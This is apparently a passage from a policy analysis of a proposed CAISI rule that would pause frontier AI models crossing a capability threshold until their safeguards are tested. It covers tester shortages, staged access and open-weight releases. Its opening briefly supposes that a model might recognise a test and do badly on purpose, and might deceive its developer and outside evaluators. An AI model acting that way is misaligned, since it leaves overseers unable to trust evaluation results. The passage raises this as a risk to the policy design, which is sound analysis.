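The design could fail at the start if a developer tests carelessly, or if the model recognizes the test and does badly on purpose. Embedded evaluators could run the test themselves, but a model able to deceive its developer might deceive them too. A model that scores 19 would stay on sale and could gain customers from models that score 20. CAISI could require weaker versions of the safeguards for models just below the threshold, but this would make the rule more complicated.

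CAISI might also run out of testers. Two teams spending 1,000 hours each on a model within a month would need about eleven full-time experts between them. If three developers crossed the threshold together, testing their models would take about 34 experts who can attack frontier safeguards and don't work for a frontier developer. CAISI might then have to renew the pause for lack of testers, which would punish developers that had finished their work.

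Unauthorized users could still get in under staged access. According to Freedom Bunker, members of a Discord group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the first day. Enforcing the ban on capabilities research would also depend on the developer's own records, because the same work can improve both security and capabilities. For instance, finding flaws in a company's training software makes that software more secure but can also make it faster.

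An open-weight model that crossed the threshold would do the most damage to the plan. CAISI could order an American developer not to publish the weights, but it couldn't stop a developer in China or take back copies that people had already downloaded. If such a model came out on day 30, keeping the closed models off the market would give defenders little further protection and could send the closed models' customers to a model with no safeguards. CAISI would do better to lift the pause early for any developer with reasonable safeguards and give far more defenders access, even though the draft would still be unfinished and untested.
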